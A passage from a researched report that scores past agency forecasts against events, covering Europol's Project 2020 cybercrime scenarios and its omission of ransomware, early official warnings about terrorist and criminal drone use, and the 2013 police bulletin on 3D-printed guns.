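| Cyber-enabled violence, and "malware for humans" | In 2016 someone sent a flashing image to an epileptic journalist and caused a seizure, but no criminal infection of an implant is known | Partial hit |
| Cyber gang wars | In 2019 two groups deleted each other's programs from hijacked cloud servers, but Europol mostly saw gangs cooperating | Partial hit |
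| Advanced criminal intelligence gathering | Europol found extortionists reading victims' financial reports to judge what they could pay | Hit |
| Targeted identity theft and "avatar hijack" | In July 2020 a Florida teenager and accomplices took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others to ask for bitcoin | Hit |
| Sophisticated reputation manipulation | In 2016 a fake press release briefly knocked 18 per cent off the share price of Vinci, a French construction company | Hit |
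| Misuse of augmented reality for attacks and fraud | Police in Missouri suspected four young people in 2016 of using the game *Pokémon Go* to find players to rob | Partial hit |
| Interference with, and criminal misuse of, unmanned vehicles and robots | A British court jailed a gang in 2018 for flying drugs into prisons by drone | Hit |
| Hacks of connected devices with direct physical impact | An attack in 2016 shut down the heating in two Finnish apartment buildings, but only researchers are known to have hijacked moving cars | Partial hit |

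That makes eight hits, eight partial hits and one open case. The score is 47 per cent if only full hits count and 94 per cent if partial hits also count. Five of the partial hits (the Nashville bomb, the Chinese face videos, the flashing image, the *Pokémon Go* robberies and the Finnish heating) each rest on a single case, and a stricter scorer could reasonably reject them.

The hits were also fairly easy to get. Most items name no attacker, place or scale, so one good example anywhere in the world over seven years is enough. "Sophisticated reputation manipulation", for instance, was very likely to be happening somewhere in 2020. The team wrote that the vast majority of its threats already existed to some degree in 2012, and so did most of the eight hits. Criminals were already stealing game items, faking clicks on advertisements and renting servers from companies that ignored the police.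 The main exception is criminal use of drones, which was still rare then.

The weaker forecasts mostly involved technology that consumers adopted more slowly than the stories assumed. Few people in 2020 wore augmented reality glasses, and hardly anyone had an implant for playing games, so criminals had little reason to attack them. The team admitted that its pace of adoption "may seem somewhat ambitious" but said it had chosen this pace deliberately, partly because technology had tended to exceed expectations. As with the Defense Science Board's table of 1996, forecasts that extended an existing crime were more accurate than those that depended on something new.

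### Ransomware

The study's largest failure was to omit ransomware from its list of seventeen activities, its three stories and the 22 features of its 2012 baseline. Seven years later Europol called ransomware the most dominant threat, and most of the police officers it interviewed named it as a top priority. Gangs were breaking into the networks of hospitals, local governments and companies, copying their data, locking their computers and threatening to publish or auction the data if the victim refused to pay. Ransoms ranged from less than a thousand euros to several million. In early 2020 one such attack disrupted Travelex, a currency exchange company with more than 1,000 shops, for several weeks, and the company reportedly paid $2.3 million.

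Project 2020 did not foresee ransomware. Two of its categories, "intrusion for monetary or other benefit" and "data destruction", are broad enough to include it, but they cover almost any computer crime. A hospital manager could not have learned from them that criminals were going to lock patient records and sell back the key.

The white paper's neglect of ransomware is strange, because both main partners knew about it at the time. Trend Micro's researchers published a paper in 2012 on programs that locked a computer and displayed a fake police notice demanding a fine. In February 2013, seven months before the white paper came out, Europol announced that it had helped Spanish police break up a gang that used such a program. CryptoLocker, which encrypted victims' files, appeared in the same month as the white paper. The fake fines were usually about €100, so ransomware may have seemed minor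 compared with attacks on pipelines and pacemakers. It grew much larger partly because cryptocurrency made ransoms easier to collect.

Other forecasters made a similar mistake with less excuse. In 2018, a year after the WannaCry ransomware disrupted British hospitals, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and the research organisation CNA wrote scenarios for 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Cybersecurity Futures 2025* (2025) reports that, on reviewing their work, they listed the evolution of ransomware among the important things they had left out.

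Project 2020 foresaw some of the harm that ransomware would cause. Baines's team expected computer attacks to injure sick people, although it had in mind attacks on home sensors, implants and data centres. In September 2020 a woman in Germany died after a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance to take her to another city. Prosecutors opened a homicide investigation but could not show that the delay had killed her.

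Europol did better over a shorter period. Its 2018 threat report described how extortionists might exploit the EU's new data protection law, which allows large fines for companies that fail to protect personal data. A criminal could tell the victim that paying the ransom would cost less than the fine. By 2020, police forces and companies had both seen this happen, and some ransom notes mentioned the fines. Europol had anticipated a specific method two years ahead, though it was reporting its own success.

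### The theft of the Ochips

One detail in the South Sylvania story closely resembled a real and important crime. Several countries in the story want to create a global virtual currency, the Ochip. Thieves break into the system and steal millions of Ochips, which delays the project and damages confidence in it.

In January 2018 thieves took about 500 million units of a cryptocurrency called NEM, worth almost €500 million, from Coincheck, a Japanese exchange. Europol put total thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges at €950 million in 2018 and €240 million in 2019. The story was right about the act and the rough date but wrong about the target, because governments support the Ochip, while the real thieves robbed private exchanges. It gave no value for an Ochip, so nobody can compare the losses. It seems fair to count the story as a partial hit. Thieves had already robbed several small bitcoin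 exchanges by 2012, so the idea was not a wild guess, but theft from exchanges appears in neither the list of seventeen activities nor the 2012 baseline.

### What can fairly be scored?

The white paper states at the start that its scenarios "are not predictions of a single future", and that their events are meant to be plausible in some parts of the world, not inevitable everywhere. This is mostly a fair defence against judging the stories as forecasts. In them, the fictional country of South Sylvania has signed an international treaty on cyberspace, and an anarchist attack on its capital's traffic system has killed people. Neither had happened in the real world by 2020, but it would be wrong to count them as false alarms, because the team invented them to make readers think about who would be responsible if they did happen.

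The defence is weaker for the list of seventeen activities. The list is separate from the stories and refers to a particular year, and the team presented it as a guide to what police might face. Criticising the study's omissions is also fair. Its stated aim was to anticipate the future of cybercrime so that governments, businesses and citizens could prepare, and a set of stories that omits the main threat partly fails to do that, even if every story is plausible.

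Baines and Rik Ferguson, a Trend Micro researcher who had worked on the study, later scored it themselves in a review called *The Benefit of Foresight*. They found that 84 per cent of the crimes they had anticipated had occurred, according to M3AAWG's *Uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prepare*, a report on a talk Baines gave to an industry group that fights online abuse. No whole number of successes out of seventeen comes to 84 per cent, so they must have counted a different set of crimes or given partial credit. Their figure lies between the strict and lenient scores above. However, it covers only the crimes they anticipated, so the omission of ransomware does not lower it.

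Some of the other successful predictions were about society rather than crime. Trend Micro's *Cybersecurity in 2030*, an article in Japanese, lists several findings from the review, including the rise of gig work such as driving for Uber, the spread of open-source software and people's willingness to trade personal data for services. These predictions were good, but they are not evidence that the team could foresee crime.

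Trend Micro nevertheless uses the review in its marketing, arguing that the predictions were accurate enough to suggest that people can anticipate how cybercrime evolves. Since the company takes credit for the successes, it is fair to count the failures too. Baines (2024) made a more reasonable point in *The Next Fifty Years of Tech*, a lecture in London, noting that the old joke about how hard it is to predict the future implies that a prediction is useless unless it is completely accurate. Project 2020 did not need to be completely accurate to be useful. A reader in 2013 could have learned from it that attackers would turn to cloud servers and power grids, but would have needed another source to learn about ransomware.

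### Project 2030

In May 2021, Baines and Ferguson published *Scenarios for the Future of Cybersecurity*, which repeated the exercise for the next decade. It kept the three stories but changed the research behind them. Baines had left Europol by then, and Trend Micro ran the project without the agency. The new study is therefore not an agency forecast, but it is still a useful test of what the two had learned.

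The new baseline combined the predictions of nine security companies with reports from Europol, Interpol and ENISA, so it no longer depended on the industry alone. The researchers also searched patents. Because of the pandemic, they replaced the workshops with an online survey, in which 101 invited specialists judged whether each of 32 statements about 2030 was too ambitious, about right or not ambitious enough. Fifty-four per cent agreed that countries would by then launch cyber attacks on each other by mistake, with no human involved. That figure measures agreement among experts, not the probability of the event, so the study again has no probabilities to test.

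The later study includes ransomware in its baseline and lists extortion as one of eight general categories of crime. This correction came late, since a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in May 2021, the month the study appeared.

Most of the new claims cannot be judged until 2030, but a few have already come true. Baines and Ferguson expected criminals to sell artificial intelligence (AI) tools that would let people with little technical skill commit serious cybercrime. In August 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a criminal in Britain, who seemed unable to write complex malicious software alone, had used its model Claude to produce ransomware and was selling it for $400 to $1,200. Baines and Ferguson also described employees having to deal with convincing digital copies of their colleagues. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company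 Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with faked versions of the chief financial officer and other staff. Both forecasts were good, though not very daring. Criminals had already used an imitation of a chief executive's voice to steal €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019.

The claims that depend on new consumer products look less promising, as they did in Project 2020. In the 2030 stories, hackers poison people by altering recipes for food printers, and scammers show advertisements to schoolchildren through their contact lenses. By late 2026 few homes had a food printer and internet contact lenses were not in ordinary use, so criminals had almost nobody to attack in these ways. The study also describes governments struggling to replace encryption that quantum computers could break, partly because there are no agreed standards. The American standards agency published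 its first standards for replacement encryption in August 2024.

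## Did agencies foresee how drones would be misused?

In 2013, the main new development that Europol's team foresaw was criminal use of drones. By then, American officials had worried about drones for more than a decade. They mostly pictured terrorists turning them into cheap cruise missiles or using them to spread germs over a city. Much of the later harm came instead from quadcopters, small four-rotor drones that anyone can buy online for a few hundred dollars.

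### Early fears, 2002 to 2005

Terrorists were interested in drones before the attacks of September 2001. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo experimented with a remote-controlled helicopter to spread the nerve gas sarin. It never used the helicopter, and in 1995 it released the gas on the Tokyo subway by hand. By October 2002 Louis Mizell, a former American intelligence officer, had counted 43 cases in which terrorists had threatened, developed or used remote-controlled means of attack, according to *Remotely Piloted Innovation* (Rassler, 2016), a history of terrorists' interest in drones.

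Official concern grew quickly after 2001, and much of it was about Iraq. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was developing drones that were probably intended to deliver biological weapons, although the Air Force's own analysts disagreed. By early 2003 officials had told reporters that President Bush was following reports that Iraq might ship such aircraft to the United States. The agencies had overstated what Iraq had. Gormley reports in *Unmanned Air Vehicles as Terror Weapons* that inspectors found after the invasion that Iraq's small drone had enough range to deliver biological weapons, but that nobody had equipped it to spread anything.

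George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave a much vaguer public warning. In *The Worldwide Threat 2004*, his testimony to the Senate's intelligence committee that February, he said that unmanned aerial vehicles were "also of growing concern" (Tenet, 2004). The sentence just before was about countries that wanted cruise missiles, so he was probably thinking of states rather than terrorists. Because he named no attacker, act or date, his warning can't be scored as right or wrong.

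Two researchers outside government were more specific. One, Eugene Miasnikov, who worked at an arms control centre near Moscow, thought drones might appeal to terrorists because they could reach places that a car bomb could not, slip past air defences and spread chemical or biological agents over a wide area. But *Threat of Terrorism Using Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Miasnikov 2004) acknowledged that such an attack would be much harder to prepare than a car bomb, and that no terrorist had yet carried one out. In July 2008 a regional branch of Russia's interior ministry ordered police officers to watch model aircraft clubs, citing his study as the reason for the ministry's interest.

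Dennis Gormley, an American expert on missile proliferation, considered two plots in about 2005. In one, terrorists would launch a converted anti-ship missile from a freighter. He thought this was beyond any small group, because Iraq's engineers had expected a similar conversion to take them three to five years. He worried more about the other plot, in which terrorists would turn a small kit aeroplane into a drone. He thought this would take at least two years and some outside help, and called it a "low-probability, but high-consequence threat". He thought model aircraft were of limited use because they could carry only small loads, but added that technical progress might soon change his assessment.

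Neither man worked for a security agency, but their studies show what a well-informed outsider could see at the time. Both understood that drones would get past defences on the ground, but Gormley wrongly assumed that a drone needed to carry a large load to be worth using.

### Why RAND called drones a "niche threat"

In 2008 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland*, the most careful of the early studies. It counts as an agency forecast because the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for it. Brian Jackson and his colleagues took the attacker's point of view and compared drones and cruise missiles with vest bombs, car bombs and mortars, according to the summary in DefenceTalk's *Evaluating Novel Threats to the Homeland* (2008).

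RAND assumed that an attacker wants to kill or injure people, damage property, or disrupt some activity. It then assessed how well each weapon would achieve these aims, given its payload, its accuracy and its chance of reaching the target. It found that drones and cruise missiles were especially good for five purposes: getting over a perimeter, striking from across a border, hitting several places at once, keeping up a long campaign, and spreading unconventional weapons such as germs.

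RAND weighed these advantages against drones' greater complexity, cost, technical uncertainty and risk. The United States also had a huge number of unprotected targets, such as shopping centres, that terrorists could attack without drones. RAND therefore expected drones to appear occasionally but not to replace simpler weapons. It called them a "niche threat" that planners should not dismiss.

RAND advised spending on police work, on controlling the spread of the technology and on recovery after an attack, SpaceNews reported at the time, because defences at the target would cost too much and protect only small areas. The recommended measures would also help against many other threats. Jackson and Frelinger (2009) generalised this reasoning in *Emerging Threats and Security Planning*, advising planners to handle niche threats within their existing security work and to rank the remaining new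 threats by how easily an attacker could carry them out.

The assumptions about cost and complexity failed first. The Chinese company DJI released its Phantom quadcopter in 2013, and within a few years a person with no pilot training could fly a steady camera over a street for about $600. Bryan Card, a major in the US Air Force Reserve, criticised RAND for overlooking the growth of this commercial market. *Terror from Above* (Card, 2018) describes an experiment in which passers-by learned to fly a small drone from a phone after three minutes of instruction.

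Card also thought RAND had misunderstood what terrorists want. Terrorists attack partly to send a message, and a small bomb that gets past a president's guards may send a stronger message than a large bomb in an undefended street. The criticism is reasonable, though RAND had allowed that a well-protected target might be worth the extra trouble to an attacker who valued it enough.

RAND treated drones as an alternative to car bombs and mortars, but a drone that carries no explosives can also be very valuable to someone who already has explosives. Islamic State later used drones to make its car bombs and mortars more accurate.

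The central argument, that attackers turn to drones when defences block an easier route, has held up better than its critics suggest. It implies that drones should be most common around prisons, armies and heavily guarded politicians, and they largely have been. In American cities, where most targets remain open, terrorists continued to use guns and vehicles. "Niche threat" was an accurate forecast for the American homeland at least until the end of 2025, but it would have been a poor one for soldiers in Iraq.

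### Predicted and actual uses

RAND's *Future Air and Missile Threats*, a brief about the Army's needs, also warned that drug lords and terrorists might threaten airports or crowded cities with crude cruise missiles based on drones. The table compares the early agency forecasts with what happened. A miss means that neither Tenet nor RAND's main findings named the misuse.

| Misuse | Early forecast | What happened | Verdict |
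|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists spread chemical or biological agents | RAND listed this among the five strengths of drones | Nobody has documented such an attack by terrorists, though Russian troops have dropped tear gas grenades from drones in Ukraine | Open case |
| Armed groups attack with explosives | RAND expected occasional use | Islamic State alone made hundreds of attacks | Partial hit |
| Attempted assassination | RAND thought protected targets might justify a drone | Drones carrying explosives went off near Venezuela's president in 2018 and hit the Iraqi prime minister's home in 2021 | Hit |
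| Scouting for other weapons | None | Islamic State guided car bombs and mortar fire | Miss |
| Smuggling into prisons | None | Prisons in England and Wales recorded 1,712 drone incidents in the year to March 2025 | Miss |
| Disruption of airports | RAND warned of crude cruise missiles | Drone sightings closed Gatwick in 2018 and several European airports in 2025 | Partial hit |
| Attacks by drug cartels | RAND named drug lords as possible users | Mexico's army counted about 260 attacks in the first eight months of 2023 | Partial hit |

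Europol's 2013 list included criminal misuse of unmanned vehicles. This counts in agencies' favour on prisons, but a prison governor would have learned little from such a broad phrase.

A state did eventually use the kind of kit aeroplane Gormley had described. In April 2024 Ukraine sent a light aircraft, converted to fly without a pilot and loaded with explosives, more than 1,000 kilometres into Russia to hit a site where Russia built drones.

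### Mosul

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized Mosul in 2014, was planning drone attacks well before it killed anyone with them. Iraqi forces later found forms that its drone crews had filled in during 2015, with tick boxes for each kind of mission, including "bombing". *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018) traced the group's commercial purchases of drones and parts to at least 16 companies in at least seven countries. Two brothers from Bangladesh handled some of this trade through businesses in Britain, Spain and Bangladesh. An American strike killed one of them in Syria in December 2015, but the programme continued.

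In October 2016 a small drone came down near two Kurdish soldiers, and a bomb that Islamic State had hidden inside killed them as they examined it. Rassler calls this the first time the group killed with a drone. Two months earlier, the Lebanese group Hezbollah had reportedly dropped two small bombs from a drone in Syria. In January 2017 Islamic State released a video of its quadcopters dropping explosives on vehicles and people with surprising accuracy, although it had presumably edited out the failures.

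By then the battle for Mosul had begun, and Pablo Chovil, an infantry officer in the US 82nd Airborne Division, was advising Iraq's elite Counter-Terrorism Service there. In *Air Superiority Under 2000 Feet*, Chovil (2018) writes that Iraqi officers had noticed drones overhead but felt no urgency about them. Then a convoy with American advisers spotted a quadcopter, and mortar shells fell near the convoy soon afterwards. A few days later, three drones hovered over an Iraqi command vehicle and dropped explosives, killing and wounding several soldiers.

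Even so, when the assault moved to the west of the city in early 2017, "neither Iraqi nor coalition planners anticipated a significant threat from drones", in Chovil's words. Islamic State sent up drones in repeated waves, and some officers counted more than thirty in a day. Fighters used the drones' pictures to steer suicide drivers around roadblocks and to correct mortar fire. American jets circled far above but could do nothing about drones the size of a shoebox, and Iraqi soldiers shot at them with rifles. For a few days, one of the best units in the Iraqi army could hardly move.

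General Raymond Thomas, who led American special operations forces, described an even worse day, when 70 drones flew and a dozen were overhead at one point. He said the Iraqi effort had nearly stopped.

The advisers ended the deadlock by mounting a jamming system on trucks and following the Iraqi troops as they advanced. Iraqi troops also bought their own quadcopters. Islamic State's drone bombings peaked that spring at between 60 and more than 100 a month across Iraq and Syria. By September 2017, as the group lost its territory, reported drone sightings had fallen to seven in a month.

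Estimates of the harm vary. American military officials believed that the bombs had killed more than a dozen people. *How the Army Out-Innovated the Islamic State's Drones* (Brown, Askonas and Allen, 2020) reports more than 100 Iraqi soldiers killed or wounded and at least 56 vehicles destroyed. A surgeon in Mosul said in February 2017 that his hospital was receiving at least ten people a day with injuries from drones. At that rate, the total would soon exceed both figures, perhaps because he was also treating civilians. On any of these counts, drones killed far fewer people than car bombs did, and their main effect was to slow the Iraqi army and frighten people in Mosul.

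Brown and colleagues complicate Chovil's account of surprise by describing the Asymmetric Warfare Group, a US Army unit whose job included predicting new threats. In 2008, the year of RAND's study, the unit's red team (people who play the attacker to find weaknesses) used small commercial drones with dummy bombs in an exercise, and the defenders could not stop them. The unit published a guide to recognising drones in 2011 and a handbook on Islamic State's drone tactics in January 2015. From May 2015 it helped train more than 200 Iraq-bound soldiers a week in Kuwait, using the drone models that Islamic State flew.

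All three authors had ties to the unit, which the Army was about to close, so they had reason to praise it. But they give dates and places, and they report that Islamic State's drones had killed no American soldiers by the end of 2020. Both accounts can be true, because American soldiers had learned to recognise a drone while the planners of the attack on west Mosul still did not expect drones to stop it. Most of the soldiers at the front were Iraqis, who had not taken the course in Kuwait.

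Agencies thus failed at Mosul mainly because they did not use existing warnings, although the best-known public studies had described a different kind of attack.

### Warnings after the quadcopter

The US Department of Homeland Security came much closer in January 2015, at a meeting on consumer drones in Arlington, Virginia. *Wired* magazine later reported that the exhibits included a DJI Phantom carrying dummy explosives, and that officials told the audience Syrian rebels were importing consumer drones for attacks. The department displayed the right kind of drone 21 months before the two Kurdish soldiers were killed. This was a partial hit, because the department was worried about attacks in the United States and the soldiers were killed in Iraq.

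Bunker's *Terrorist and Insurgent Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, published by the US Army War College in August 2015, was another early warning. It imagined attacks with a single drone, a group of drones, and a swarm that steered itself. The first two kinds of attack had happened within two years. A foreword called the analysis counterintuitive, because Americans usually thought of armed drones as their own weapon.

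On 10 October 2018, FBI director Christopher Wray told a Senate committee that drones "will be used to facilitate an attack" on American soil, and gave a large crowd as an example of a vulnerable target, according to Euronews (2018). He gave four reasons, including how easily people could buy and fly drones. His warning was firmer than almost all of the agencies' other public warnings, but he didn't say by when he expected an attack.

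The FBI had a motive to emphasise the danger from drones because it wanted new powers, although that does not make it wrong. In June 2018 it sent Brunner (2018), an official from its critical incident branch, to a hearing on a bill that would give federal agencies power over hostile drones. President Trump signed those powers into law days before Wray spoke, as Shepardson (2018) reported in *FBI chief says threats from drones to U.S. 'steadily escalating'*.

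Wray could point to one American case. According to ExecutiveGov, Rezwan Ferdaus had planned to fly explosives into the Pentagon and the Capitol in jet-powered model aircraft and was serving 17 years in prison. Undercover FBI agents had supplied the explosives, so the case was better evidence of intent than of ability.

In July 2024, Thomas Crooks flew a drone for about eleven minutes near the site of a Donald Trump rally in Butler, Pennsylvania, before shooting at Trump and killing a spectator. Wray described the flight to Congress. Read literally, his forecast was correct, because he had used the broad word "facilitate" and a drone did help someone attack a mass gathering. But in 2018 he had also cited the apparent attempt to kill Venezuela's president, according to Scripps News' *FBI director says drones will be used in terrorist attacks*, so he probably had armed drones in mind. It seems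 fairer to call the forecast partly correct.

In July 2025, two Justice Department witnesses, Torphy and Hardee (2025), quoted the same sentence to another Senate committee. They wrongly dated it to 2016, before Wray took office. They said the threat of a terrorist drone attack "remains significant", and also listed smuggling, spying and criminals using drones to watch the police. By then, the official description of the threat included the uses that the early studies had neglected.

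*From Targeted to Targeters*, a master's thesis finished in July 2021 at the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, contains the forecast that is easiest to check. It called terrorist drone use a niche threat that would "become mainstream within the next five years". The university disclaimed the thesis as an official view, so it is a borderline example of an agency forecast. The thesis's evidence included a count by two researchers of 440 drone attacks by armed groups, nearly all since August 2016. About 98 per cent were in the Middle East, and Islamic State and Yemen's Houthi movement were responsible for four-fifths of them.

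The forecast's five years ended in July 2026. *Going the Distance*, from the Combating Terrorism Center, describes how Hamas used drones together with rockets and gunmen in its attack on Israel in October 2023. The thesis had examined three groups in detail. One of them, Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, used armed drones in the offensive that overthrew Syria's government in December 2024. An offshoot of another, Boko Haram, attacked a Nigerian army base with armed drones that same month. Rebels in Colombia brought down a police helicopter with a drone in August 2025, killing more than ten officers. The forecast was right about armed groups that hold territory or fight armies. It was wrong if "mainstream" means part of the typical terrorist attack in Europe or North America, but the student's examples suggest a narrower meaning, limited to those armed groups.

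### Ukraine, Europe's airports and the new laws

The war in Ukraine has changed the scale of the problem. By 2025 drones had made a strip about 20 miles deep along the front so deadly that Inside Unmanned Systems' *2025 Proved the Case for Drone Defense* calls it a "death zone". In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in lorries, drove them close to Russian air bases and destroyed or damaged long-range bombers. RAND had concluded in *Armed and Dangerous?* that armed drones were "rarely transformative", according to Shephard Media's *Threat of armed UAV proliferation questioned*. That fairly described the wars RAND could study at the time, but few officers in Ukraine would accept it now.

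States can also still surprise each other. In April 2024, Iran launched a large salvo of drones and missiles at Israel, which surprised American war planners, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Drones and Mass Salvo Attacks* (2025). President Biden had said publicly the day before that he expected an attack soon, so the surprise can only have been its size or form.

By July 2026 the Mitchell Institute (2026), an American air power research group, was warning that cheap drones had made air bases a central target. It argued that isolated perimeter defences would not solve the problem. RAND had also doubted such defences in 2008, but it wanted to spend the money on police work, while the Mitchell Institute wants several layers of air defence.

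Drones have also disrupted countries at peace. On the night of 9 September 2025 about twenty Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO forces shot down only four. Later that month drone sightings closed Copenhagen's airport for almost four hours, and Denmark's prime minister called it the most serious attack yet on the country's infrastructure. Sightings also closed Munich's airport twice in early October and Brussels' in November. Many officials suspected Russia, but investigators seldom found a drone or a pilot, and some of the reported drones turned out to be ordinary aircraft. Police had the same difficulty after sightings at Gatwick disrupted about 1,000 flights in December 2018, and nobody ever faced trial. Airports have to close whether or not a reported drone is real, which makes them extremely cheap to disrupt.

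Terrorist drone plots in Western countries have been fewer and less successful. In November 2024 the FBI arrested a man in Nashville who prosecutors said was about to fly explosives into an electricity substation. In May 2025 it arrested a former National Guard soldier in Michigan who had allegedly flown a drone over a military site to help plan a mass shooting for Islamic State. That October Belgian police detained three young people in Antwerp on suspicion of preparing a drone attack on politicians, including the prime minister. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* judges that much of the technology used in Ukraine is within reach of well-supported extremist groups, but the suspects in these three cases had nothing like that support.

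Governments have responded mainly by letting more officials stop drones. The 2018 American law allowed the homeland security and justice departments to disable or destroy drones that threatened certain people and places. The American Civil Liberties Union objected, fearing for free expression. Local police still had no such power, even at crowded stadiums. In October 2025, Germany's cabinet approved a bill to let the federal police shoot drones down. In December 2025, Congress extended the American powers to prison staff and to state and local police who complete federal training. Neither Tenet nor RAND had mentioned the problem of drones at prisons.

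## Did 3D-printed guns become the danger that police described in 2013?

Like small drones, 3D printers became cheap enough for hobbyists in the early 2010s. A 3D printer builds an object from a digital file, one thin layer of plastic at a time. In May 2013 a law student in Texas fired a pistol that was almost entirely 3D-printed, and within weeks American police had a bulletin about the danger. Among other things, they feared that metal detectors would miss printed guns, a worry about guns that was already almost thirty years old.

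### The plastic pistol of 1986

In January 1986 two Washington Post columnists reported that Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, was trying to buy an Austrian "plastic pistol", the Glock 17. Gun-control groups soon called it the "Hijackers Special", according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. Time's *High-Technology Threats* reports that Noel Koch, a Pentagon official, hid a Glock in his bag and walked through three metal detectors at Washington's National Airport. This seemed to confirm fears that the gun could evade airport security, but its barrel, slide and springs were metal and did show up on airport scanners, so staff error may have mattered as much as the gun's design.

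The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF), which enforces federal gun laws, was calmer. According to Capitalism Magazine's *Unicorns, Jedi, and Plastic Guns* (2004), a senior ATF official told Congress in 1986 that many of the reports about the Glock were "wildly inaccurate". At a House hearing summarized by the Office of Justice Programs, the ATF said that existing detectors could find every gun then in production, but a witness from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment said that manufacturers could already make an all-plastic gun that detectors would miss. The ATF was right about the guns of the time, and nobody had yet made the gun that the technology office described. A hobbyist came close in 2013 with a 3D printer.

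Congress settled the matter with the Undetectable Firearms Act (*Public Law 100-649*, 1988), which requires guns to be as easy to detect as a handgun-shaped piece of stainless steel weighing 3.7 ounces (about 105 grams). Their main parts must also be recognisable on an airport X-ray. According to *The 1986 Plastic Gun Panic*, by the gun-rights group Gun Owners of America, the law banned no gun that anyone had ever made. The Glock later became one of the most common pistols in the United States.

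### The bulletin of May 2013

Cody Wilson, the Texas student, called his single-shot pistol the Liberator and published the files through his company, Defense Distributed. *Ghost Guns*, an American Library Association article, reports that people downloaded them at least 100,000 times in two days before the State Department ordered him to take them down. The design complied with the 1988 law because it included a steel block. But the Congressional Research Service's *Gun Control* (2018) pointed out that the block played no part in firing the gun, so a criminal could remove it.

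On 21 May the Joint Regional Intelligence Center, through which police forces around Los Angeles share intelligence with federal agencies, issued a three-page bulletin. Fox News obtained it and published extracts. The table covers the bulletin's main claims one at a time.

| Claim in the bulletin | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to the files "may be impossible" | The files kept circulating despite a government order and years of lawsuits | Hit |
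| Metal detectors "may fail to detect the Liberator" | In 2021 agents seized another printed pistol that a certified detector missed, but there is no known attack in which someone carried one past a detector | Open case |
| People may get printed guns without a background check | A convicted felon in Wisconsin made them in his basement | Hit |
| Printed guns can lack serial numbers | They usually do | Hit |
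| Better and cheaper printers are likely to make more sophisticated printed guns easier to get | Police in 20 American cities recovered ten times as many in 2024 as in 2020 | Hit |

Four of the five claims were correct, which is a good record, but some were easier to get right than others. The claim about serial numbers was already true when the bulletin came out, and it was also true of every other home-made gun.

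The analysts' bolder prediction, that the files would be as hard to control as pirated music and films, was correct. The State Department's order rested on export rules, so it never stopped Wilson from distributing the files inside the United States. In 2018 the department settled with him and agreed to pay $40,000 of his legal fees. A group of states persuaded a federal judge to block publication the day before it was due to start, but copies had already been on file-sharing sites for five years.

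The analysts wrote that whether a metal detector picked up a printed gun would depend on how sensitive the detector was. An unnamed police source was less careful, telling Fox News that the detectors at events attended by the president would not pick one up and asking whether America was ready for "pat-downs at every event".

The Wisconsin case supports the technical claim. ATF's *Privately Made Firearms* reports that in November 2021 agents searched the home of a man who had been trading home-made guns for methamphetamine and found a working printed pistol. It did not set off a metal detector certified for American airports. The ATF called this the first documented police seizure of such a gun. Rick Vasquez, a former ATF firearms expert, told The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence, that modern security equipment had adapted to threats that contain no metal. His statement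 can be consistent with the Wisconsin test because airports also use body scanners and X-rays, while many courthouses and stadiums rely on metal detectors.

Other agencies were more cautious in 2013. Victoria Baines, who then ran Europol's Project 2020, told the BBC that month that criminals were more likely to get guns by traditional routes. She added that the risks might emerge as printing became easier and cheaper, which is what later happened, though she gave no date. In November the ATF released films of its tests. One printed Liberator exploded on the first shot, and another, made from a different plastic, fired eight times. Congress renewed the 1988 law for ten years that December without adding anything about printing.

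### What police have found

The best American figures come from Everytown, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, which collected police data from 20 cities that had tracked printed guns for five years. WBHM's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* reports that these cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. New York City alone recovered 33 in 2023 and 123 in 2024. Part of the increase may be due to officers learning to recognise printed guns. The ATF has no comparable national figure, because its tracing system did not record printed guns properly until August 2024.

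Europe and Australia have no reliable public totals either. News reports up to mid-2024 mentioned about 330 arrests worldwide over printed guns, including 30 in Britain and 26 in Australia. In one French operation that year, police arrested 14 people linked to a trafficking network and found seven complete printed guns and 24 conventional ones. Dutch police had noticed an increase in printed guns by 2022, but *Dutch Police Confirm Increase in 3D Printed Guns* reports that they still considered the supply small compared with that of ordinary guns.

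Recent cases show that the trade continues. In August 2026 Britain's National Crime Agency (2026), which handles serious crime, announced a sentence of four and a half years for a man who was making a printed gun when officers arrested him in 2021. The agency's experts printed the missing parts from his files and fired the gun. In the same month Australian detectives charged a solicitor in Moree, New South Wales, after allegedly seizing four guns and weapon blueprints, according to NBN News' *Solicitor charged over 3D printed firearms* (2026).

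Seizure figures that mix guns with parts can make working guns seem more common than they are. In October 2026 police near Christchurch announced that they had seized more than 300 items. New Zealand Police's *One before the courts after hundreds of illegal 3D printed firearms* (2026) lists only five of these as fully working printed guns. A joint operation with Australia that week seized 67 illegal guns and 1,489 printed parts in New Zealand, according to News Wire's *39 arrested, 67 guns seized in NZ trans-Tasman firearms crackdown* (2026). The two counts may overlap.

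### Extremists, rebels and two killings

Most of the printed guns that work well contain ordinary metal parts. The bulletin mentioned files for "firearms components", but the published extracts focus on the Liberator and on future guns with even less metal. Designers mostly used more metal instead, wherever plastic was too weak. This difference matters in the two attacks that people most often associate with printed guns.

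On 9 October 2019 Stephan Balliet, a German right-wing extremist, tried to force his way into a synagogue in Halle, where about fifty people were observing Yom Kippur, but the door held. He shot dead a woman passing by and then a man in a kebab shop. Balliet had made several guns himself and wrote that he wanted to prove improvised weapons worked. Some had printed plastic components, but the guns he used to kill were mainly metal. They jammed repeatedly, which probably saved lives. Calling Halle an attack with 3D-printed guns is therefore misleading, though printing helped him assemble his collection.

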